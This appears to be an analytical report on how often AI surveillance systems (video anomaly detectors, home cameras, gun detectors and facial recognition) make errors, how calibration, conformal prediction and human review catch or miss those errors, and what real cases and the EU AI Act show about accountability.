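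The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the list of types. With the same types and the same three-second clips, recall ranged from 9% to 53% depending on the wording, and longer instructions often did worse than medium ones. The best wording for the ShanghaiTech collection did poorly on CHAD, where it never scored above 0.21. A police force that picks its instruction at one site should therefore expect to retest it at the next.

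Yao and colleagues argue that the model could see the events but didn't know which ones to report. This is plausible, because what counts as an anomaly depends on the site. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cerberus* that ShanghaiTech counts prolonged loitering as an anomaly, although it looks like harmless walking. But a list of anomalies taken from the test collection also gives the model some of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues had a language model guess the anomalies and then looked for matches, their software found only 27% of anomalous frames on ShanghaiTech. Their set-up was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an operator writing a list for a new site also has to guess.

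Clip length and picture quality made less difference. Three-second clips usually gave better results than one-second clips on ShanghaiTech but not on CHAD. CHAD has sharper video, yet its best score was lower, so a lack of visual detail wasn't the main obstacle.

The 81% precision would not survive on an ordinary street. By Zheng and colleagues' count, 42% of ShanghaiTech's test frames are anomalous. If $p$ is the share of clips that are anomalous, the share of normal clips that the winning combination wrongly flagged is:

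$$\text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{p}{1-p} = 0.533 \times 0.232 \times 0.74 \approx 9\%$$

The true share is probably higher, since one anomalous frame makes a whole clip anomalous. A camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so at 9% the system would raise about 2,600 false alerts a day. If one clip in 1,000 were anomalous, precision would be below 1%. Footage of an empty car park may be easier than a test collection, but it would have to be far easier for this system to be usable.

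### Do newer models do better?

The newest models with published surveillance results are mid-sized ones that anyone can download. *RoMod* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen3-VL, each with 26 to 35 billion parameters and no training for the task. On XD-Violence, the collection of violent videos, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 both reached an average precision of 71% and Qwen3-VL reached 77%, where guessing would give 24%. On UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes, all three had an AUC of only 57% to 59%.

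General skill with video is therefore a weak guide to performance on surveillance. *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists the same Qwen3.6 model at 82.5% on Video-MME, a test of general questions about videos, not far behind the 86.4% of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Video-MME and UBnormal measure different things, but someone who saw only the Video-MME score would probably not expect near-chance results on UBnormal.

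The strongest models may well do better than any of these. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite show only what a cheap model did with short clips, but cost matters when a city has thousands of cameras running all day.

### Opposite errors on the same footage

Models of similar size can make opposite errors. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about seven billion parameters on UCF-Crime. The researchers took one frame per second and asked the models questions such as whether the frame showed fighting. They then checked 5,909 frames by hand.

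| Model | Share of frames showing the crime that it flagged | Share of other frames that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

Despite its impressive figure in the first column, InstructBLIP was only 1.2 times as likely to answer "yes" when the crime was visible as when it wasn't, so its answer carried almost no information. Qwen2.5-VL was about four times as likely, but it missed the crime in three-quarters of the frames that showed it.

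On 50 videos of normal activity, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 0.07% of frames. At that rate, each camera would still produce about 60 false flags per day for each type of crime, although many would be consecutive flags from a single incident.

The wording of the questions also changed these results. Cavasin and colleagues phrased each question in three ways. When they asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the checked frames. The software counted those answers as no alert.

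The team recommends Qwen2.5-VL and reports that it cut review time by more than 85%. This figure compares processing time with the length of the videos and doesn't include the time people need to check the flagged frames. Two members of the team work for CY4GATE, an Italian security company.

An older test shows how an instruction can make a model flag more videos or fewer. For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,203 home-camera videos, just over half of them showing an anomaly, and tested models from 2024. With a plain instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 81% of the anomalies, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 42% of the normal videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 26% of the anomalies and flagged about 6% of the normal videos.

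The researchers then gave both models a definition of an anomaly and told them to describe the video and reason about it before deciding. Claude's recall fell to 60% and Gemini's rose to 64%, while both now flagged about 14% of normal videos. Because the models had started with opposite errors, these similar results suggest that much of their initial difference came from how readily they answered "yes", and less from what they could recognise.

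### Brake lights and a house fire

Home cameras that write descriptions have raised false alarms, the opposite of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's error. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes a woman in Houston whose Wyze camera alerted her at work that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. The same camera later reported a funnel-shaped reflection in her window as a tornado. A Ring camera on Long Island identified a raccoon as a bear, and a Blink camera in Florida identified its owner, who was sweeping in brown clothes, as a brown bear.

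These cameras can also fail to raise concern when they should. When another Blink customer stood in front of his camera in a horror-film clown mask, the alert accurately said that a person was standing on the porch and looking around, but it didn't mention the mask.

Wyze says its descriptions are usually accurate and improving with customers' feedback, and Ring says its descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. Neither company gave an error rate, so these stories show what can go wrong but not how often. Even rare errors would affect many people. If a home gets 20 descriptions a day and one in 1,000 is badly wrong, its owner will see a bad error about every seven weeks, and a million such homes will get 20,000 of them a day.

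The two errors probably have a common cause. Both kinds of system produce the most probable text for an unclear picture, and which text is most probable depends on the task. A model asked whether a two-second clip is anomalous can answer "normal" without identifying anything, and that is a safe guess because most of its training video was ordinary. A model that has to describe the clip has no equivalent safe answer. It must name the red glow, and "fire" is a common name for a red glow near a house at night. The clown-mask alert shows that descriptions can also err toward the ordinary.

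An invented detail in fluent text is harder to spot than a low score. A motion alert only prompts the owner to look, but a message that a house is on fire may prompt a call to the fire brigade. Descriptions should therefore always come with the video.

### Privacy filters and bias

Operators may want to hide people's identities before a general model analyses the video, particularly if the model runs on another company's computers. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects four small models' ability to tell fights from normal scenes. Without a privacy filter, accuracy was 82% to 86%. Blurring faces lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5 percentage points and raised every model's false positive rate by 2 to 10.5 points. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points, which the researchers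 attributed to inconsistencies between frames. They ran each test once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A filter that anonymizes people can also hide evidence. In *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring*, Asres, Jiao and Omlin (2026) mask each person with a solid colour, but they had to adapt the masking so that it didn't cover overlapping objects such as weapons.

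Asres and colleagues also warn that unbalanced training data can bias anomaly detectors by race, gender, age or religion. Hiding skin and clothing might reduce this bias. But there is little evidence on how large the problem is, because evaluations of these models rarely seem to compare error rates between groups. Yao and colleagues, for instance, break down their results by instruction and clip length, not by who appears in the clips. A model that was more likely to label running as suspicious when the runner was a young Black man could get the same F1 score as one that treated everyone alike. The National Physical Laboratory could find such differences in face matching only because it knew its participants' ethnicity and gender.

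### Do the remedies work?

Context descriptions give the model more information to judge than a handful of frames does. In *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) split the task into three branches. One describes the place and what usually happens there, another draws coloured boxes around moving objects and people, and the third summarises events in order. Each branch checks for anomalies separately, and the system raises an alert if any of them finds one.

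Accepting an alarm from any of the three branches raised recall on UCF-Crime from 51% to 69% but lowered precision from 100% to 93%, or about seven false alarms in 150 normal videos. Requiring all three branches to agree cut recall to 43%, the same trade-off as with two sensors. On UBnormal, the any-branch rule raised recall only from 20% to 30%.

The description of the place is the most relevant part for errors like the brake-light fire. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a sudden brightening in a car park at night made the ordinary method report an anomaly. The branch that used a description of the place, a car park with cars coming and going, correctly classified the video as normal.

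More context does not help if the model never receives the frame that shows the event. These recall figures come from 32 frames per video, or about one every 19 seconds in a ten-minute video. Kim and colleagues show a case where all three branches missed a brief event that fell between frames.

Question-and-answer chains make the model examine a video step by step. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model asks questions, a vision-language model answers them from the video, and a supervising model directs the exchange. The last round of questions is about crime. The best-performing version raised the F1 for detecting anomalies on UCF-Crime from 40% to 52%, but lowered the F1 for naming the type of crime from 48% to 43%.

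The final questions about crime seem to matter more than reasoning in general. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised detection by only about one point and lowered the naming score to 34%. Domingos and colleagues think that extra reasoning about everyday details pushes the model further towards "normal". Questions that presuppose a crime could push it the other way, so the false alarm rate needs checking on long, uneventful video. One version also has the model record people's demographics and clothing before answering questions about crime, which could easily introduce bias that an F1 score wouldn't reveal.

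Cascades deal mainly with cost. Zheng and colleagues' system, Cerberus, first drops frames without movement. A small model then compares the rest with rules about what is normal at that site, and a large model examines only the doubtful ones. If the small model takes time $T_s$ per frame, the large one $T_l$, and a share $\rho$ of frames goes on to the large one, the average time per frame is:

$$T = T_s + \rho\,T_l$$

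On the team's hardware, the small model took 0.084 seconds per frame and the large one 0.85. Sending 5% of frames on to the large model would therefore take about 0.13 seconds per frame on average, nearly seven times as fast as using the large model for every frame. Dropping still frames first saves more time. Cerberus averaged 58 frames per second when 1% of frames were anomalous, although the researchers created that condition by duplicating normal frames.

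The 97.2% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues report is their cascade's AUC as a percentage of a slower system's AUC. On ShanghaiTech, the cascade had 89% precision and 48% recall, so it missed about half of the anomalous frames. Its AUC was 82.7%, only slightly below the 84.2% that the large model reached alone, so most of the misses would have happened without the cascade.

A cascade can't recover an event that its first stage discards. If the filter keeps 95% of anomalies and the large model recognises 53% of those it receives, overall recall is about 50%. Asres and colleagues call the large model only after a small detector has raised an alert. This saves more computing and lets the large model explain the alert, but the large model can't detect events that the small detector missed. Operators of either design should regularly have someone review a random sample of the discarded video.

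## Can errors be caught before anyone acts on them?

People and software catch many errors before anyone acts, but they are least reliable when a check matters most. A model's confidence score can help identify doubtful alerts, but it often stays high when conditions change and the model starts to fail. Human reviewers reject many false alerts, though they are more likely to see a match when a machine has suggested one. A correct review helps only if everyone who received the alert learns the result, which didn't happen in Baltimore County in 2025.

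### What does 90% confidence mean?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. If a calibrated weapon detector gives 90% confidence to each of 100 alerts, about 90 of them show weapons. Testers measure miscalibration by sorting alerts into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

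$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of alerts in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a detector gives 95% confidence to 60 alerts, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. It gives 70% confidence to another 40, and 28 of them (70%) are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Engineers often treat overconfidence with temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised. The method divides a model's raw scores by one constant, chosen on labelled examples. In the example, a constant of about 2.1 turns 95% into 80%, as it should, but also turns 70% into 60%. The ECE falls only to 0.04. The order of the alerts doesn't change, so the detector is no better at telling a gun from a phone.

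The accuracy of a confidence score also depends on the base rate. Suppose half the pictures in a test set show guns, and a score of "90%" is right nine times out of ten. Pictures with guns then get that score nine times as often as pictures without them. On a camera where one picture in 1,000 shows a gun, the same score means the probability of a gun is 9/(9 + 999), or 0.9%.

Something like this may have happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, where schools use software from the company Omnilert to look for guns on camera. The alert that brought armed police to Kenwood High School had a confidence of 90%, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts required staff to call the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun*. The comparison is rough,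 because the 1% covers alerts of every confidence, and an alert can correctly detect a gun, such as a guard's pistol, without requiring a call to the police. Still, any staff who took "90%" to mean a 90% chance that a student was armed were probably badly misled.

A model that is well calibrated in ordinary conditions can also become poorly calibrated when the input changes. Under the SoundBreak attack, for example, an audio-visual model's confidence stayed high while nearly all its answers were wrong.

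### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A sound classifier trained to recognise only gunshots, fireworks and engines must divide 100% probability among those three labels, whatever the microphone picks up. It could assign a 95% probability of "gunshot" to the sound of a nail gun. Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One common version stores the numerical features of ordinary training examples and measures how far each new input lies from its nearest neighbours among them. It marks the input as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a set limit.

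Developers often set that distance so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. With 15,800 faces in an average London deployment, the other 5% makes 790 warnings even if nothing is wrong. The check is more useful for a whole camera than for one face. If the share of unfamiliar faces rises from 5% to 40% at dusk, the operator knows that conditions have changed, without anyone labelling a picture. This works even when the system raises no alerts, as with the drone detectors that found nobody in dim light.

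Cai and Koutsoukos did something similar for video in 2020, in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They measured how unfamiliar each camera frame from a driving simulator was and combined the results over successive frames, so that a warning depended on a run of unfamiliar frames instead of a single one.

However, a check for unfamiliar inputs can miss errors on ordinary-looking images. It would not flag a sharp daylight picture of a wanted man's brother, even if the system mistook him for the wanted man. It probably also would not flag a picture of a teenager holding something small and dark at his hip, even if the system mistook the object for a gun.

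### Letting the system decline to decide

Abstention means the system makes no decision when its confidence is too low. The operator gives up some decisions in exchange for fewer errors among the rest. The benefit depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases. The table compares the detector from the calibration example with another that is right equally often. Each abstains on its 40 least confident alerts out of 100.

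| | Alerts decided | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector, deciding everything | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Detector from the example, abstaining | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Detector with better-ordered confidence, abstaining | 60 | 3 | 5% |

Calibration matters when someone has to choose the cut-off. If acting on a false alert costs $C_w$ and referring a case to a person costs $C_r$, the system should act by itself only when its probability of being right, $p$, satisfies:

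$$(1-p)\,C_w < C_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 1-\frac{C_r}{C_w}$$

If a wrongful stop is 50 times as bad as a review, the cut-off is 98% confidence. If the model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, that cut-off would produce ten times as many wrongful stops as the operator expected.

Someone also has to review the cases that the system declines to judge, because otherwise any real incidents among them will be missed. The software that tested LLaVA-1.5 on crime footage, for instance, counted the model's "uncertain" answers as no alert.

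### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. It works with any model, calibrated or not. For a sound classifier with an error target of 5%, the set would include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average.

1. Collect 999 labelled clips that played no part in training, recorded in the conditions where the system will work.
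2. Give each clip a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th as the cut-off. The position comes from (999 + 1) × 0.95. Suppose this score is 0.82.
4. For each new clip, keep every label whose score is at most 0.82, that is, every label with a probability of at least 18%.

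If the model gives a new clip 60% for gunshot, 30% for firework and 10% for engine, the set contains gunshot and firework. The operator could let the system act on sets with one label and send the others to a person.

The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new clip's score, for its true label, together with the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 clips come from the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore falls in the first 950 places with a probability of 95%, and whenever it does, the true label is in the set. (This is an average over possible collections of 999 clips. With any one collection, the real figure will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.)

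The 95% is also an average over all clips, so it guarantees little about rare events. If one clip in 1,000 contains gunfire, the software could leave "gunshot" out of every set and still include the correct label for 99.9% of clips. Developers can prevent this by choosing a separate cut-off for each label, but they need at least 19 real gunshots to set one with a 5% error rate. Even then, up to 5% of harmless clips may get "gunshot" as their only label. That could mean about 50 false alarms for each real gunshot, so developers still need to calculate precision.

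### Why the guarantee fails when conditions shift

The counting argument doesn't hold if the new clip comes from different conditions. Suppose the developers collected their 999 clips on dry days, and rain makes the model worse. If only 85% of rainy clips score below 0.82, the sets contain the right answer for 85% of those clips, not the 95% promised in the manual. Long recordings can cause the same problem even in dry weather, because a thousand frames from one minute of video are nearly identical and provide little information about next week's footage.

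One remedy is to give more weight to existing examples that resemble the new conditions. This works only if there are such examples, and a collection of daytime pictures has none that look like midnight.

Gibbs and Candès proposed another remedy in 2021, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They adjust the working error target $\alpha_t$ after every decision:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

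Here $\alpha$ is the intended 5%, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when one set in 20 is wrong, so the long-run error rate approaches 5% however conditions change. But each update requires the right answer, which is never available for a watchlist camera because nobody knows which wanted people it missed.

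*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa et al., 2024) describes a method that enlarges the prediction sets when the model is more uncertain about new images, without needing the correct labels for them. It performed nearly as well as methods that use labels, but it relies on the model's uncertainty rising when its accuracy falls, which barely happened under the SoundBreak attack.

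*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) proposes a method for models that combine pictures and text. The method adjusts for the difference between a model's training data and its new task. Across 15 image datasets, it made the prediction sets up to 20% more efficient while keeping the guarantee. It still needs labelled examples from the new task, so it would help a city that installs a general model and labels some local footage, but not if conditions then change, as they would with the first snowfall.

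### How many false alerts get past a reviewer?

In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000, the software raised 9 true alerts and 17 false ones. If a reviewer accepts every true alert and rejects 80% of the false ones, 3.4 false alerts remain on average. Precision rises from about a third to 73%, but more than one approach in four still involves the wrong person.

A second reviewer who independently rejected 80% of the remaining false alerts would leave 0.7 and raise precision to 93%. In practice the reviewers won't be independent, because both see the same blurred picture and the alerts that got past the first reviewer include the closest lookalikes. If the second reviewer rejects only 30% of the remaining false alerts, 2.4 are left and precision is 79%.

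These false alerts are also harder to judge than ordinary pairs of strangers, because the software has compared a face with thousands of others and picked those most like it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

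### Does the machine's suggestion change what people see?

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence justifies. Someone may accept a wrong alert despite visible differences, or miss an event because the machine didn't flag it.

Fysh and Bindemann tested the effect on face matching in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). People compared pairs of faces that carried an on-screen label, such as "same" or "different". Most labels were right. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes on pairs with wrong labels.

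In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin tested 376 volunteers to find the reason. The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, which moved ratings by a full step on the response scale, but didn't make people worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people less. "Automation bias" may therefore be a slightly misleading name here, since any earlier verdict seems to have the same effect.

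A shift like this can undo much of the benefit of review. Suppose a reviewer working without a suggestion accepts 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones. In a standard model where perceived similarity follows a bell curve, lowering the similarity the reviewer requires by half a standard deviation raises those shares to 91% and 37%. The reviewer would then accept about six of the 17 false alerts instead of three, and about eight of the nine true ones instead of seven.

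Human review can make a good algorithm's results less accurate. In five experiments published in 2023 as *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock gave people suggestions from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with its help than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many correct suggestions. They often failed to correct the system's mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people usually judge correctly.

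These were laboratory tasks, so the size of the effect in police work is uncertain. The proportion of false alerts also matters, because a reviewer who rejects 99 alerts out of 100 may start to dismiss them all. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that volunteers searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

### How a cancelled alert brought armed police

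Baltimore County's gun detector produces that kind of workload. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that it raises 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so that is only about one false positive per camera every two years.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen had a bag of Doritos while waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him. According to the lawsuit, the company's staff reviewed the image before approving the alert. In *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, CBS News reports that Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified and forwarded it within seconds.

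The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with schools review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
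| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The county's reviewers caught the error and canceled the alert within two minutes, 17 minutes before police arrived. (CBS News places the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline and the lawsuit both give the earlier time.) Police still responded because the alert had gone to 15 people at once, five from the schools and ten from the police, before the reviewers had checked it. Everyone except the reviewers was supposed to receive it only for awareness.

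The principal opened the alert from a text message, played the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's education inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner. The lawsuit says she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on the claims, but the inspector general's account would explain what happened without a deliberate override.

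According to the complaint, she sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it, and at least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. WMAR-2 News reports that the suit also alleges the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

Sending an unreviewed alert to many people makes this failure much more likely. If each of 15 recipients has an independent 2% chance of missing a cancellation (an invented figure), there is a 26% chance that at least one will miss it. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but with a dozen false alerts a day, someone may eventually act on one.

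The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and train executive staff and police twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm the earlier training, because nobody supplied attendance records. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

The inspector general also found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers objects and movement, not race or gender. This is weak evidence, because the face matchers that produced more false alerts for Black women didn't take race as an input either. Only a comparison of false alerts between groups could settle the question, and even that wouldn't cover what people did with the alerts. Allen's grandfather questions whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

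### The right alert and the wrong shopper

Staff at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's have acted against people whom facial recognition software apparently never matched. In January 2026, staff at its Elephant and Castle shop in London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and escorted him out after another customer triggered an alert. Rajah had to send a photograph and a copy of his passport to Facewatch, which supplies the system, before the company confirmed that he wasn't on its database, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*.

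On 6 August, two managers in East Dulwich told shopper Matt Arnold to leave because of an incident earlier that week. Sainsbury's and Facewatch again said that the software had correctly identified someone else. As he left, Arnold saw his own face circled in red on a monitor, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. This seems to conflict with the companies' account, unless the monitor circles every face it detects.

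Sainsbury's requires a trained manager to check every possible match before anyone acts. But the alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. By then the manager has to find a stranger in a busy shop from a picture, a second face-matching task done by eye and from memory.

Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, a figure that covers two algorithms and a human check but not what happens after the alert reaches the shop. The company sent British retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. An error rate of 0.02% would mean about 60 false alerts. According to the companies, the alerts in the Rajah and Arnold cases were correct, so neither case would be among the 60.

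Sainsbury's turned the system off in East Dulwich and promised more training. Live alerts had resumed there by October, according to TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*. In November, staff in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher, and Facewatch again said it had correctly flagged a known shoplifter, according to the aggregator Head Topics in *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life*. Three similar errors in a year suggest that more training may not be enough and that the way staff match an alert to a person in the shop needs redesigning.

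### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police who search stored images have more time to check a match than shop staff do. Alvi Choudhury was arrested in January 2026 after such a search, in which Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes. He lived 100 miles away in Southampton and said he had never visited the city, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Inquiries about where he was that day might have cleared him before his arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also cites a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whose case reached court.

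In Detroit, a further check made a false match look stronger. Software matched a blurred picture of a thief from a shop's camera to Robert Williams's old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who hadn't witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

Such a line-up adds little, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. As an example with invented percentages, suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the witness picks an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone solely on a face match, or on a line-up that directly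 follows one. They need independent evidence, such as a phone record placing the suspect near the scene.

### The November 2026 inspection

British police already have a similar rule. An operator first verifies the match and passes it to investigators, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The investigators must then corroborate it, but the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in November 2026 that they don't always do so. Some less experienced investigators didn't know this was required, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

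The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. About a third didn't know that a face match doesn't meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, and nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

Only 13% of eligible users responded to the survey, and those who didn't may know more or less than those who did. But the survey covered people who use the database, and most of the existing guidance and training is designed for them. Investigators who only receive the results could well be less informed.

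Records are too poor to show how often this leads to harm. Police make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, and forces must audit 1% of them. According to LBC, two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none. The inspectorate couldn't establish whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't, because so many forces can't account for their searches.

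The missing checks matter because police have chosen to rely on them. After tests revealed the bias, police chiefs raised the match threshold in November 2024, which reduced both false matches and useful ones. They lowered it again the same month after officers complained. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that police were confident that training and established practice protect the public from the bias. The inspection and the survey give good reason to doubt that they do.

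### Which review designs have evidence behind them?

The best-supported design has a person and an algorithm judge the faces separately, then combines their judgements. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 20 difficult pairs of faces. Averaging the ratings of one forensic examiner and the best algorithm gave better results than averaging those of two examiners. The person's mistakes were independent of the machine's because neither had seen the other's answer. On most alert screens, the person sees the algorithm's judgement before making their own, because the alert itself indicates a probable match.

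Evidence also supports using specialist examiners, but they are slow. Those in Phillips and colleagues' study had three months to compare 20 pairs of face images. That may suit a serious criminal investigation, but an officer beside a facial recognition van in Croydon has only seconds before the person walks away.

People with exceptional memory for faces may be a faster alternative. Mike Neville, who founded a unit of such officers in London, points out that the Metropolitan Police put names to 10,431 images of suspects in a year, only 2,126 of them through software. But these figures, reported by New Statesman, don't show how many identifications were wrong or whether people and software worked on equally difficult images.

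The evidence for short training courses is much weaker, although nearly every organisation in these cases has promised more training. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues found that short courses did little or nothing to improve accuracy. Training can still teach a rule, such as that a match isn't evidence, but it is much less likely to teach someone to distinguish similar faces, such as those of brothers.

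Some simpler rules are based on cases rather than experiments. Roseville's staff verify each number-plate alert, and none of the city's 1,011 misreads led to a stop, probably in part because comparing seven characters is easier than comparing two faces. The Baltimore case suggests sending an alert to one reviewer first and to everyone else only after approval. This would delay the response when the gun is real, though the county's reviewers needed only two minutes. It would also help if cancelling an alert replaced the picture on every phone, so that nobody could open the old one.

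Few operators know how often their reviewers catch false matches. Airport security managers test their screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images, and a police force could test its reviewers by mixing known false matches into their queue. With 50 test matches, a reviewer who rejects 80% of false matches in the long run would usually score between about 69% and 91%. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches most errors from one who approves nearly everything. The force would have to keep the test alerts from reaching officers on the street.

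## What do laws and standards require, and what would a testable requirement say?

Most laws and standards require testing of surveillance systems but don't set maximum error rates. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, British police forces choose their own thresholds, and the main technical standards explain how to measure errors but not how many are acceptable. A testable requirement has to state the maximum error rates and the conditions in which they apply. Checking it can take a lot of testing. For example, showing that a camera raises fewer than one false alert per 50,000 passages takes about 150,000 passages without a false alert.

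### Accuracy and human checks in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists remote biometric identification among these systems. This means recognising people at a distance by their face, walk or other traits, without their active involvement. Number-plate readers and gunshot detectors probably fall outside this category because they identify cars and sounds, although a misread plate can also lead to a stop at gunpoint.

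The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and to problems in its surroundings, which may involve backup equipment or a fail-safe plan. It must also resist attackers who tamper with its training data or feed it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

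Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act contains no error rates. Article 9, in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The supplier defines them, so one company could allow one false alert per 1,000 passages while another allows one per 100,000. Biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need an outside assessor, but the assessor has no official figure to compare with the supplier's choice. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

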